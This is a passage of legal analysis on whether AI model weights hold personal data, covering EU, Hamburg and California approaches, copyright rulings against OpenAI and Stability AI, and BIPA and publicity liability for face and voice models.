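Five months before the board's opinion, the data protection authority (DPA) of the German city-state of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that language models don't store personal data. Software breaks each sentence into tokens, often splitting a name into several pieces, and training adjusts weights that express how tokens tend to follow one another. The authority reasoned that no entry in the model corresponds to a person, so what remains after training "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

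The authority did not exempt companies that run chatbots. An output about a real person is personal data, and people can demand access, correction or erasure for inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. The authority also argued that a correct personal detail in an answer doesn't prove the model stored it, since a program that produces likely text will sometimes be right by chance. It added that extraction attacks generally take disproportionate effort.

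Storing only fragments of a person's data does not mean that a model stores no personal data. A JPEG file also consists of numbers that describe small blocks of a picture, none of which identifies anyone, yet a JPEG of a face is personal data. Whether model weights are personal data depends on whether the pieces can be put back together. The EDPB similarly notes that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection.

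*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt depends on the application. The same weights might therefore be classified differently in a general chatbot and in a tool that sorts invoices. IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?*, written by lawyers, argues that storage is the wrong question. Germany's regulators had not settled the matter by mid-2025, when the federal data protection authority (BfDI) ran a public *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

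### Hamburg's reasoning applied to faces and voices

The Hamburg paper is about language models, and its reasoning applies poorly to image models. Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits captions into tokens, but the network trains on the whole picture together with its caption, which can tie a name directly to a face. When the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" returns her Wikipedia portrait, the association is direct and targeted, and the match is too close to be chance.

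The answer for voice models depends on their design. Older speech generators that store a row of numbers for each training speaker contain the kind of entry that Hamburg's data protection authority found missing from language models. Modern cloners that work from a supplied sample have no such row. Many of them predict short slices of sound, much as a language model predicts tokens, and their input usually includes no name that could call up a particular training speaker. The authority's argument is strongest for these cloners, but without an extraction test nobody can say whether it holds.

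### Who has to be able to identify the person?

One company may be able to identify people from information that another company cannot. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, without telling the commenters that it would.

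The court held that data treated this way, called pseudonymised data, is not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient can't reasonably find out who is behind the codes, it may not be personal data for that recipient. But the agency could identify the commenters, and its duty to tell them about recipients depended on its own position when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify them. The title of Chiara (2025), *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, sums up how many lawyers understand the judgment. The ruling formally interprets the privacy regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

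The developer of an image model has the training pictures and captions, so it can look for memorized people far more efficiently than a small business that downloads the model. Under the court's approach, the weights could be personal data for the developer but not for the business. The developer's duties to the people it recorded still apply, because they are judged from the developer's point of view.

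The approach protects the downloader less than it seems to. Somebody who gets a portrait by typing a name has already identified the person. An unnamed portrait is only slightly harder to identify, because public face search engines can find other pictures of the same face. An unnamed voice is much harder, because there is no comparably easy way to look up a stranger's voice, and a listener would have to know the person already or have a recording to compare.

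Releasing weights can also make them personal data again for the developer. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the court held that the numbers are personal data for the companies that receive them if those companies can reasonably link them to people. In that case they are also, indirectly, personal data for the manufacturer that makes them available. A developer that publishes a model therefore has to consider whether the most capable person likely to download it could reasonably link the weights to people.

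### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. One change would have redefined personal data so that information isn't personal for a company merely because someone else could identify the person. A business running a downloaded model could then have considered only what it could itself recover from the model.

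The member states rejected that change. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains an earlier draft, in which a new Article 29a would require the EDPB to follow up *EDPS v SRB* with an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. In June the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a version that added a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to others, as a developer does when it publishes weights.

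The more important change for faces and voices may be a new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. The Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026) reproduces part of the Commission's version, which requires developers to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If they still find some in the training data or the model, they must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they must keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

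The Commission evidently assumes that a model can contain personal data, since its proposal provides for removing such data from models. A recital it proposed, quoted in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, names generative video models among those whose training data "may in some instances be retained". The April draft dropped that recital and the article it explained, but kept the Article 9 exception.

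Successive drafts narrowed the exception. The April draft limited it to "incidental and residual" sensitive data, meaning data the developer never set out to process, so a company that deliberately trained on face templates couldn't use it. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a May draft excluded data collected through prompts and gave re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort. If that example survives, a hosted service could respond to a finding that its weights contain someone's sensitive data by blocking the output. A developer that had released the weights couldn't do this, because it doesn't control other people's copies.

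None of this is law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, and the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Parliament and the member states can begin negotiating only after that. The privacy campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments to the privacy parts of the package (*Ranking*, 2026), so the final wording is hard to predict.

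### California's amendment

Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2025, added a list of formats to the California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information. Personal information can exist on paper, in image and audio files, and in abstract digital formats, which include compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information.

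This rules out the argument that weights, by their nature, cannot hold personal information, but it doesn't make every model personal information. The content must still relate to a particular Californian or be reasonably linkable to them, and the act excludes information that is lawfully available to the general public.

That exclusion matters for people who never enrolled, because a developer that trained on published interviews could argue that whatever its model retained of the speakers was already public. Biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge never counts as publicly available. But the act defines biometric information by its use, or intended use, to establish identity, so a developer would reply that it was building a speech generator, not identifying speakers.

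The right to deletion is narrower still, because it covers only information that a business collected from the consumer. A customer whose voice enrollment recordings went into general training can rely on it, but a podcaster whose episodes a developer downloaded probably can't, even if the model reproduces the podcaster's voice perfectly.

"Capable of outputting" needs a limit for the same reason as "could" does in Illinois, since a voice cloner can output the voice of anyone whose sample it receives. The sensible reading is again that the system must be able to output the information without someone having just supplied it. A company could also use the word "systems" to argue that its service, with its filters, is incapable of outputting a memorized portrait, even though the bare weights would produce it. The EDPB's approach doesn't allow that argument, since regulators must also consider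 direct access to the weights.

### Two copyright rulings that disagreed

In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether model weights contain copies of training data, and they reached opposite conclusions. The cases were about copyright, but both courts had to deal with the same technical facts.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT returned largely intact in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training text and only reflect what they learned from the whole set, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The Munich regional court rejected both arguments. It found that the lyrics were too long and too close to the originals for the match to be chance, so the models must have memorized them. The court treated this memorization as a reproduction inside the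 model, even though the words existed only as probabilities spread over the weights, because a person could make them perceptible again with technical help.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that it must have contained a copy at some point and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

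The Munich and London rulings disagree less than they seem to. GEMA showed the Munich court nine texts that the model had output. Getty's argument on this point relied on the copying done to make the weights, not on the weights storing its pictures. The finding that Stable Diffusion doesn't store its training pictures is true of nearly all of them, but not of the hundred or so that researchers extracted from version 1.4. A claimant whose own portrait came out of the model would bring the London court different evidence from Getty's.

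Neither result applies directly to privacy. Copyright protects a particular photograph or text, so infringement requires something close to a copy, whereas data protection covers any information about an identifiable person. Stable Diffusion's new pictures of Barack Obama copy no photograph but are plainly information about him, so a model that contains no copies can still hold personal data. The Munich reasoning is still relevant, because if weights can contain a song as a set of probabilities, it is harder to maintain Hamburg's argument that such numbers can't contain a person's details.

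Both judgments came from courts of first instance. In December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing-copy point. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when issued, and OpenAI said then that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps.

### Three models under these tests

The entries in the table are judgements about how the tests would probably come out, not rulings.

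| Model | EDPB opinion | Hamburg's reasoning | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adapter trained on one person | Not anonymous | Hard to apply, since the whole file is tied to one person | Personal information, at least together with the base model |
| A large image model with a few memorized photographs | Not anonymous if they come out with reasonable effort | Stores no personal data, though outputs can be personal data | Personal information about the people it can depict, unless the pictures were public |
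| A voice cloner with no stored speakers | Depends on tests the developer should have run | Stores no personal data | Probably not, if the voice comes from the user's sample |

Adapters are the easiest weights to classify as personal data. The EDPB's example concerns voices, but a face adapter has the same purpose, and Yao showed that hiding the trigger word doesn't prevent an attacker from recovering the person. The only real complication, from *EDPS v SRB*, is that someone who steals an adapter for a private base model, without access to that model, may hold a file that identifies nobody. The file is still personal data from the start for the company that made it, because the company has the base model and the customer's account.

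For the large image model, the answer depends on what counts as reasonable effort. The 2023 search of Stable Diffusion generated 175 million images to find 109 near-copies. At two seconds per image on one graphics processor, that would take about 97,000 hours, or $97,000 at a dollar an hour. Few people would spend that much to find out whose portraits the model can reproduce. But testing one caption takes only 500 images, or 17 minutes, and because the researchers have published the prompt for Ann Graham Lotz, a single image may be enough to recover her portrait. The likelihood of recovering it therefore can't be called insignificant. Version 1.4 would fail the test even if it produced no near-copies, because it draws new, recognisable pictures of people who appear hundreds of times in its training data.

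A finding that the model isn't anonymous is of limited help to somebody who appears in the training set once. People can request erasure only of data about themselves, and the weights can hold Lotz's portrait without holding theirs. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can't tell whose data it has needn't act on an erasure request unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Someone who still has the photograph and its caption could supply them, and the company could then generate the 500 images and look for a match, but in nearly every case it would find none.

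The search that defeated pruning starts from the picture itself, so an attacker learns only that the picture was in the training data. The EDPB includes membership tests among the attacks that developers should check, so such a search is still relevant to whether the weights are personal data, though presumably less so than a portrait that someone could extract without already having it.

The voice cloner is the most uncertain of the three. No cloner could meet a literal reading of the board's condition that no output may relate to people in the training data, because a user can always upload a clip of one of those people. But the rest of the opinion is about data obtained from the model, so a voice that comes from the user's sample shouldn't by itself make the weights personal data. The service still processes personal data when it handles the sample.

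Only one experiment, the retraining of VoiceBox, measured what the weights add, and the effect was small. An average difference of 0.021 in similarity is unlikely to show that any one person was in the training set, let alone recover their voice. But the experiment covered only one model and ten speakers. A developer that wants to claim its model is anonymous should run the no-sample test suggested earlier for voice cloners. Unlike outsiders, the developer knows who was in the training set, and under the opinion the regulator can ask to see the result.

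## Who is liable, and for what?

The service that enrolled someone is the easiest party to hold liable, because the plaintiff can point to a recording, a template and the lack of signed consent. A claim against the developer of a shared model is harder, because the plaintiff has to show what the developer did with a recording it got elsewhere. No court seems to have awarded damages for a face or voice recovered from a model's weights. But companies have paid large sums for collecting biometric data without consent, and judges have let claims go ahead over products that allegedly imitate a real person's voice.

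| Party | Main wrong | Laws most likely to apply | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that enrolled the person | Collecting without a valid release, keeping data too long, poor security | BIPA, Texas and Colorado biometric laws, GDPR | The customer signed a release that covers what it did |
| Developer that trained the model | Taking faceprints or voiceprints from recordings without consent | BIPA, GDPR | It never held anything that could identify the plaintiff |
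| Business that deploys the model | Recording its customers, or publishing an imitation | Privacy and publicity laws, GDPR | It holds no biometric data and imitated nobody |
| Host of published weights | Distributing a model built to depict someone | State laws on imitation tools and digital replicas | Immunity for other people's content, or lack of knowledge |
| User who asks for the likeness | Publishing the imitation | Publicity, digital replica and intimate-image laws | Consent, parody or news reporting |
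| Attacker who extracts it | Breaking in, or making a new template or likeness | Computer crime laws, BIPA, GDPR | The attacker lawfully had the model |

### The service that enrolled the person

An Illinois customer can sue under BIPA without showing any harm. The state's supreme court held in 2019 that breaking the law's notice and release rules is enough, in a case about a theme park that scanned a boy's thumbprint. In Texas and Colorado, only public officials can enforce the biometric laws. Texas can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, and Meta settled such a case with the state for $1.4 billion in 2024.

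Poor security is a separate violation under BIPA's subsection (e). A company must protect identifiers with the standard of reasonable care in its industry, and at least as well as it protects its other confidential information. An avatar service that kept its model weights under tight access controls but left customers' face templates in an ordinary storage folder would probably violate the second requirement, even if the folder met industry standards.

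European customers have less to prove. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a company that suffers a breach has to prove its security was appropriate, though the breach alone doesn't show that it was inadequate. A customer's fear that thieves will misuse the data can also count as harm.

### Consent through terms of service

The service's best defence is consent, which worked for Meta in September 2026. A California resident had claimed that Meta broke an anti-hacking law by collecting his voiceprint when he used Messenger (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026). A federal judge dismissed the proposed class action because the man had agreed at sign-up to let Meta use his personal data, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

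Anti-hacking laws generally forbid using someone's computer or data without permission, so broad permission is a natural defense. General sign-up terms probably don't satisfy BIPA, which requires specific written notice and a written release. Kimery (2026) notes in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* that the separate Illinois case against Meta over the same kind of recordings continues.

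Terms of service can also limit how customers sue. American courts generally enforce clauses that send disputes to arbitration and forbid class actions, so a service with such a clause may face individual claims of a few thousand dollars instead of one claim for millions. But if thousands of customers file at once, the arbitration fees alone can be high.

None of this binds people who never accepted the terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a lawsuit against Otter.ai, which makes an AI note-taker for meetings, but let the claims over biometric voice data proceed, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The plaintiffs say Otter.ai doesn't get consent from everyone in a meeting before recording.

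### What BIPA damages add up to

BIPA sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company commits a new violation every time it scans someone. White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingerprints to open their pay records, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

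The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting a person to "at most, one recovery" when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method. The same limit applies when a company repeatedly discloses the identifier to the same recipient. The legislature didn't specify whether the change applied to lawsuits already under way, and three federal trial judges decided that it did not apply to them.

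The Seventh Circuit reversed all three in April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) explain the court's reasoning in *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*. In Illinois, a change to people's rights and duties normally applies only to the future, while a change to remedies also applies to pending cases. The court classed the amendment as a change to remedies because the legislature had changed only the section on damages, not the duties or the right to sue. It also thought that judges probably have discretion over BIPA damages, in which case the amendment didn't take a guaranteed sum from any plaintiff.

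The Seventh Circuit's ruling binds federal trial judges in Illinois. But as Hutchinson points out in *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, the Seventh Circuit was predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and that court could still disagree.

Suppose an avatar service enrolled 100,000 Illinois residents without a valid release, made a new face template in each of 20 sessions, and sent the templates to one outside vendor without consent. It also never published a retention schedule. The total depends heavily on how a court counts:

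| Method of counting | At $1,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every session, as before the amendment, for collection alone | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| One recovery per person | $100 million | $500 million |
| One per person for each of three subsections: retention schedule, release and disclosure | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| One per person for each of BIPA's five subsections, if the service also profited unlawfully and had poor security | $500 million | $2.5 billion |

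Lawyers disagree about which of the last three rows is right. Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* describes the limit as one recovery per person. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* describes it as one recovery per person for each method of collection, so a service that collected both a face and a voice might owe two. Loevy & Loevy, which represents the Illinois journalists and narrators suing over voice models, claims one recovery for each subsection and cites *Clay* in support.

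The wording somewhat favors the plaintiffs. BIPA allows recovery "for each violation", and the amendment limits collection and disclosure in separate clauses, so a company that did both seems to owe two recoveries. The amendment doesn't mention the duties on retention, profit and security. But *Clay* was about timing, so it is weak support for any way of counting subsections, and a judge who found the total excessive could award less.

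Payments have been much lower than the maximum. In 2022 a jury found that the railway BNSF had recklessly violated BIPA 45,600 times, once for each truck driver whose fingerprints it had scanned, which led to a $228 million award. The judge threw out the award because damages are discretionary, and the case settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver. Facebook's $650 million settlement over its photo-tagging feature covered about 6.9 million people, or $94 each. At those rates, the claims of 100,000 residents would settle for between $9 million and $165 million, before lawyers' fees.

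### The developer that trained the model

Most people in a training set have no contract with the developer and no enrollment record, so they have to rely on laws about how their data was collected. Loevy & Loevy's complaint against Meta alleges that the company breached every subsection of BIPA. Earlier sections covered the allegations about consent, retention and profit, and the rest concern what Meta did with the finished models.

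The plaintiffs allege that Meta disclosed their voiceprints to its affiliates, to vendors, and, by releasing model weights, to the public. If a court accepted the last claim, every download of a voice model could count as a disclosure of biometric data. The 2024 amendment would help Meta less than usual, because it limits recovery for repeated disclosures only if they go to the same recipient. With 100,000 people in the training data and 10,000 downloaders, damages of $1,000 per person per downloader would total $1 trillion. No judge would award that, but the total may make judges reluctant to accept that releasing the weights discloses voiceprints.

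One argument for the plaintiffs' security claim is weaker for Meta's voice cloner Voicebox than for the speech models Meta released. The plaintiffs point out that Meta withheld Voicebox's weights because people might misuse it, and argue that Meta protects its own products better than it protected their voices. But if their voices are in the weights, withholding the weights also protects their voices.

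They also sue under the Illinois Right of Publicity Act, which requires written consent to use someone's identity for commercial purposes. The act defines identity as an attribute that identifies a person to an ordinary viewer or listener. Listeners don't hear anyone's voice when a model is trained, so this claim probably requires an output that people would recognise.

The developer's best defence is that it never made or kept a voiceprint (see the last two sections). It can also argue that the relevant conduct happened outside Illinois, which ended the earlier suits against Amazon and Microsoft. Time limits probably won't help much, because people have five years to sue under BIPA, Meta released the models at issue in 2023, and the plaintiffs filed in May 2026. In case Meta collected some of the recordings earlier, the plaintiffs also argue that each use of a model is a new violation that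 restarts the five-year period.

In Europe, regulators can fine a developer up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for training without a legal ground.

### The business that deploys someone else's model

A restaurant chain that buys a voice assistant, or an advertiser that buys a synthetic narrator, didn't train the model and may never hold a template. A customer can still sue either the business or its supplier over a conversation with the product. Shannon Carpenter sued McDonald's over its drive-through assistant. A woman who ordered a pizza by phone sued a supplier, ConverseNow, whose assistant answers calls for restaurants including Domino's. She alleged that ConverseNow's servers recorded her name, address and card details without her knowledge. A judge let her claims under California's Invasion of Privacy Act proceed in August 2025, according to Duane Morris' *California Court Allows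 Privacy Claims Against AI Voice Assistant*.

If the supplier keeps all the voice data, the business can argue that it never possessed any. The Seventh Circuit's Samsung ruling supports that argument, because possession under BIPA requires some control over the data. A business that runs the model on its own servers loses this defence.

A developer's unlawful training can also create legal problems for companies that use its model. According to the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models, a company deploying a model that still contains personal data should first make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. It should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation, and investigate more thoroughly where the risk to people is greater. A business choosing a voice model for a bank's phone line would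 have to investigate more thoroughly than one captioning holiday videos. This duty doesn't apply to a business running an anonymous model.

BIPA imposes no such duty to investigate, but it forbids a company to purchase or "otherwise obtain" an identifier without a release. If weights hold voiceprints, a business that downloads the weights has arguably obtained those voiceprints. A business that downloaded the weights after learning of a court ruling to that effect would struggle to argue that it was merely negligent.

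A more immediate risk for an advertiser is that its synthetic narrator may sound like a real person. In New York, using a living person's voice in advertising without written consent is unlawful, even if the advertiser didn't know whose voice it was. Knowledge matters only for punitive damages. An advertiser's best protection is a contract in which the supplier promises that it has the speaker's consent and agrees to cover any claim, though the speaker can still sue the advertiser.

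### The host of published weights

Sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face distribute models that other people upload. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for content that others supply. It makes an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes a state right of publicity. As a result, a host can be sued over that right in Pennsylvania but is immune in California.

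Tennessee has gone furthest towards making a host liable for the model itself. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose is producing a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. An adapter trained on one actress fits that description closely, unlike a general image model. Whether Section 230 overrides the act for uploaded models is unsettled.

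Laws about published pictures and recordings fit model files less well. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover an adapter that can make more of them.

European hosts may have less protection than they expected. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, a Romanian company whose classified-ads site had carried a fake advertisement offering sexual services with a woman's photographs and phone number. The court held that the company was responsible under the GDPR for personal data in the advertisements, couldn't rely on the usual exemption for hosts, and had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. A site whose users publish adapters for making sexual pictures of real women looks similar, though no court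 seems to have applied the ruling to one.

Even where the law is favourable, a suit against a host can fail because the content has already been removed. A Japanese voice actor sued TikTok's operator to remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), the Tokyo District Court dismissed the claim in September 2026 because the videos were already gone. The court still said, apparently for the first time in Japan, that exploiting the commercial appeal of someone's voice without permission can infringe their publicity rights.

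### The user and the attacker

The person who asks for an imitation and publishes it is usually the most clearly at fault. Using someone's face or voice to sell something violates the right of publicity in many American states, and knowingly publishing an intimate deepfake without consent is a federal crime. Users can raise parody, commentary and news reporting as defenses, and most of these laws don't cover a clip that nobody else sees. But the user is often anonymous and rarely has much money, so plaintiffs tend to sue the company behind the tool.

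That company then blames the user. Suno, which makes a music generator, faces a proposed class action by musicians including Jason Isbell, who allege that typing an artist's name produces songs that evoke that artist. Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a prompt is the user's act, that its software replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, and that nobody owns a style. The judge denied the request in November 2026, but only because the musicians had filed a new complaint, according to The Tokyo Ticker. Suno can therefore make the same arguments again.

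A company whose own model produces the imitation is more exposed to liability than a host, because it isn't just passing on something the user made. Women are testing this in a lawsuit against the maker of Grok over sexual deepfakes of them. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge's decision did not address who is responsible for the pictures.

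Breaking into a server and copying templates or adapters is a computer crime, but downloading a public model and searching it for faces probably isn't, because the developer gave out the file. It is less clear whether prompting a hosted model until it reproduces a portrait is a crime. Doing so may break the service's terms, but the US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* makes it hard to treat misuse of permitted access as hacking.

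BIPA and the GDPR can apply to what the attacker does after extracting a face. BIPA covers private individuals as well as companies, so an attacker who computes a template from the face needs a release from the person it belongs to. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but not publishing or selling a stranger's face. A researcher testing a model for leaks has a much better case than a thief, particularly if they avoid publishing private people's faces and tell the developer first.

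### When the output sounds like a real person

An imitation claim doesn't require the plaintiff to find anything inside the weights. David Greene, the former NPR host, sued Google in January 2026 over the default male voice in NotebookLM, which he says has his tone, cadence and mannerisms. His complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), brings claims under California's right of publicity statute and its common-law right of publicity, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

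Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's claims were really about copied recordings, which only federal copyright law covers. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July in *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). He held that the claims concerned what NotebookLM produces rather than what Google put into it, and that copyright covers a particular recording but not a voice.

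He relied on *Midler v. Ford*, a 1988 case in which an advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler after she had turned down the job. Google argued that *Midler* concerned a human impersonator, but Breyer replied that its rule is about imitating voices in general. He also noted that copyright law would override Greene's unfair competition claim if it rested on the copying itself, which could also be a problem for plaintiffs who attack the training data.

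A California state judge refused to dismiss the case in October, as Coats reported, but Greene still has to prove that Google imitated him.

Google says the voice belongs to a professional actor it paid, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. If so, Greene's claims may have different outcomes. In *Midler*, the court rejected the claim under California's statute because the voice in the advertisement was the impersonator's own, but it allowed the judge-made claim because the agency had deliberately copied a famous voice to sell a product. The use of an actor could therefore defeat Greene's statutory claim, but it would defeat his judge-made claim only if Google hadn't chosen or directed the actor to sound like him.

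Greene's technical evidence looks thin so far. A forensic analysis mentioned in the same report gave 53% to 60% confidence that the voice was trained on his recordings. Read as a probability, that is only slightly better than even odds. Emails about how Google picked the voice would be more useful.

The plaintiffs in *Lehrman v. Lovo* knew how the company had obtained their voices. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings to anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr. They allege that the buyers worked for Lovo, a voice generation company, and promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. The actors later found clones of their voices on sale under made-up names.

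In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. He let them pursue claims for breach of contract and under New York's privacy and consumer protection laws. Copyright was little use against the clones, because a new recording that only imitates an old one doesn't infringe the old one's copyright. An enrolled customer might make a similar contract claim if a service promised to use recordings for one purpose and then sold a voice made from them.

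In January 2025, Illinois added a rule for such imitations to its Right of Publicity Act. The rule prohibits knowingly making an unauthorized digital replica available to the public. A digital replica is an electronic representation of a real person's voice, image or likeness, made with AI or other technology, in a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person didn't perform. It counts only if a reasonable person would believe it is that person. Anyone who helps after learning of the violation can also be liable. The person depicted can claim at least $1,000.

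The requirement of actual knowledge protects hosts and developers until somebody complains. A single still picture is probably not an audiovisual work, so the definition wouldn't cover a faked photograph, which would have to come under the older rule on commercial use. An adapter is neither a recording nor a film, so the new rule covers what people make with it but not the file itself. The rule also doesn't address training, so a developer with fully licensed data can still break it. The musicians suing Suno similarly allege that its latest model still imitates named artists, although Suno says it trained the model only on licensed music.

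### Orders to destroy a model

Payment doesn't remove a face or voice from a product, and some regulators and plaintiffs have sought remedies that apply to the model itself. The leading precedent is the 2021 settlement between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, although it was on by default for most of them. It also alleged that Everalbum used their photos to develop face recognition technology and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

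The order required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the face templates of users who hadn't consented, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. The FTC treated the models as something the company had gained by deceiving people, so it didn't have to show that a face could be recovered from them. This makes destroying a model easier to justify than it would be under a law that protects only the identifiers inside it. But Everalbum agreed to the order, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed it.

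Clearview AI sells police forces a face search engine built from billions of pictures taken from the web without consent. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a class settlement that gives the people depicted a 23% stake in the company, valued at about $52 million, because Clearview couldn't afford to pay damages in cash. The settlement didn't require Clearview to delete its database or stop collecting faces, an omission to which more than 20 state attorneys general had objected. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had barred it from selling access to its faceprints to most private companies. Several European regulators have fined Clearview and ordered it to delete data on their countries' residents, but they have had trouble enforcing the orders because the company has no office in Europe.

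The journalists and narrators want a remedy like the one in the Everalbum case. They ask the court to make Meta either destroy its voice models and the products built on them or retrain the models without the plaintiffs' data. BIPA lets judges issue injunctions, and Barnes & Thornburg expect plaintiffs to seek more of them now that *Clay* has reduced the damages.

Judges usually weigh an injunction's cost against the harm it would prevent, and that comparison may favour Meta. Retraining the model without a few speakers would be expensive and, if the experiments on voice cloners are a guide, would change it very little. An order covering every Illinois speaker would have more effect, but Meta would first have to identify them, and the plaintiffs themselves allege that it kept no records of which recordings came from Illinois. A judge might instead order Meta to delete the original recordings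 and any templates, and to leave those speakers out of future models.

European regulators have stronger powers, because they can order a company to erase data it processed unlawfully. According to the European Data Protection Board's opinion, they may require a developer to retrain a model or, if nothing less would work, to delete it. Neither an American nor a European order would reach other people's copies of the speech models Meta has already published.
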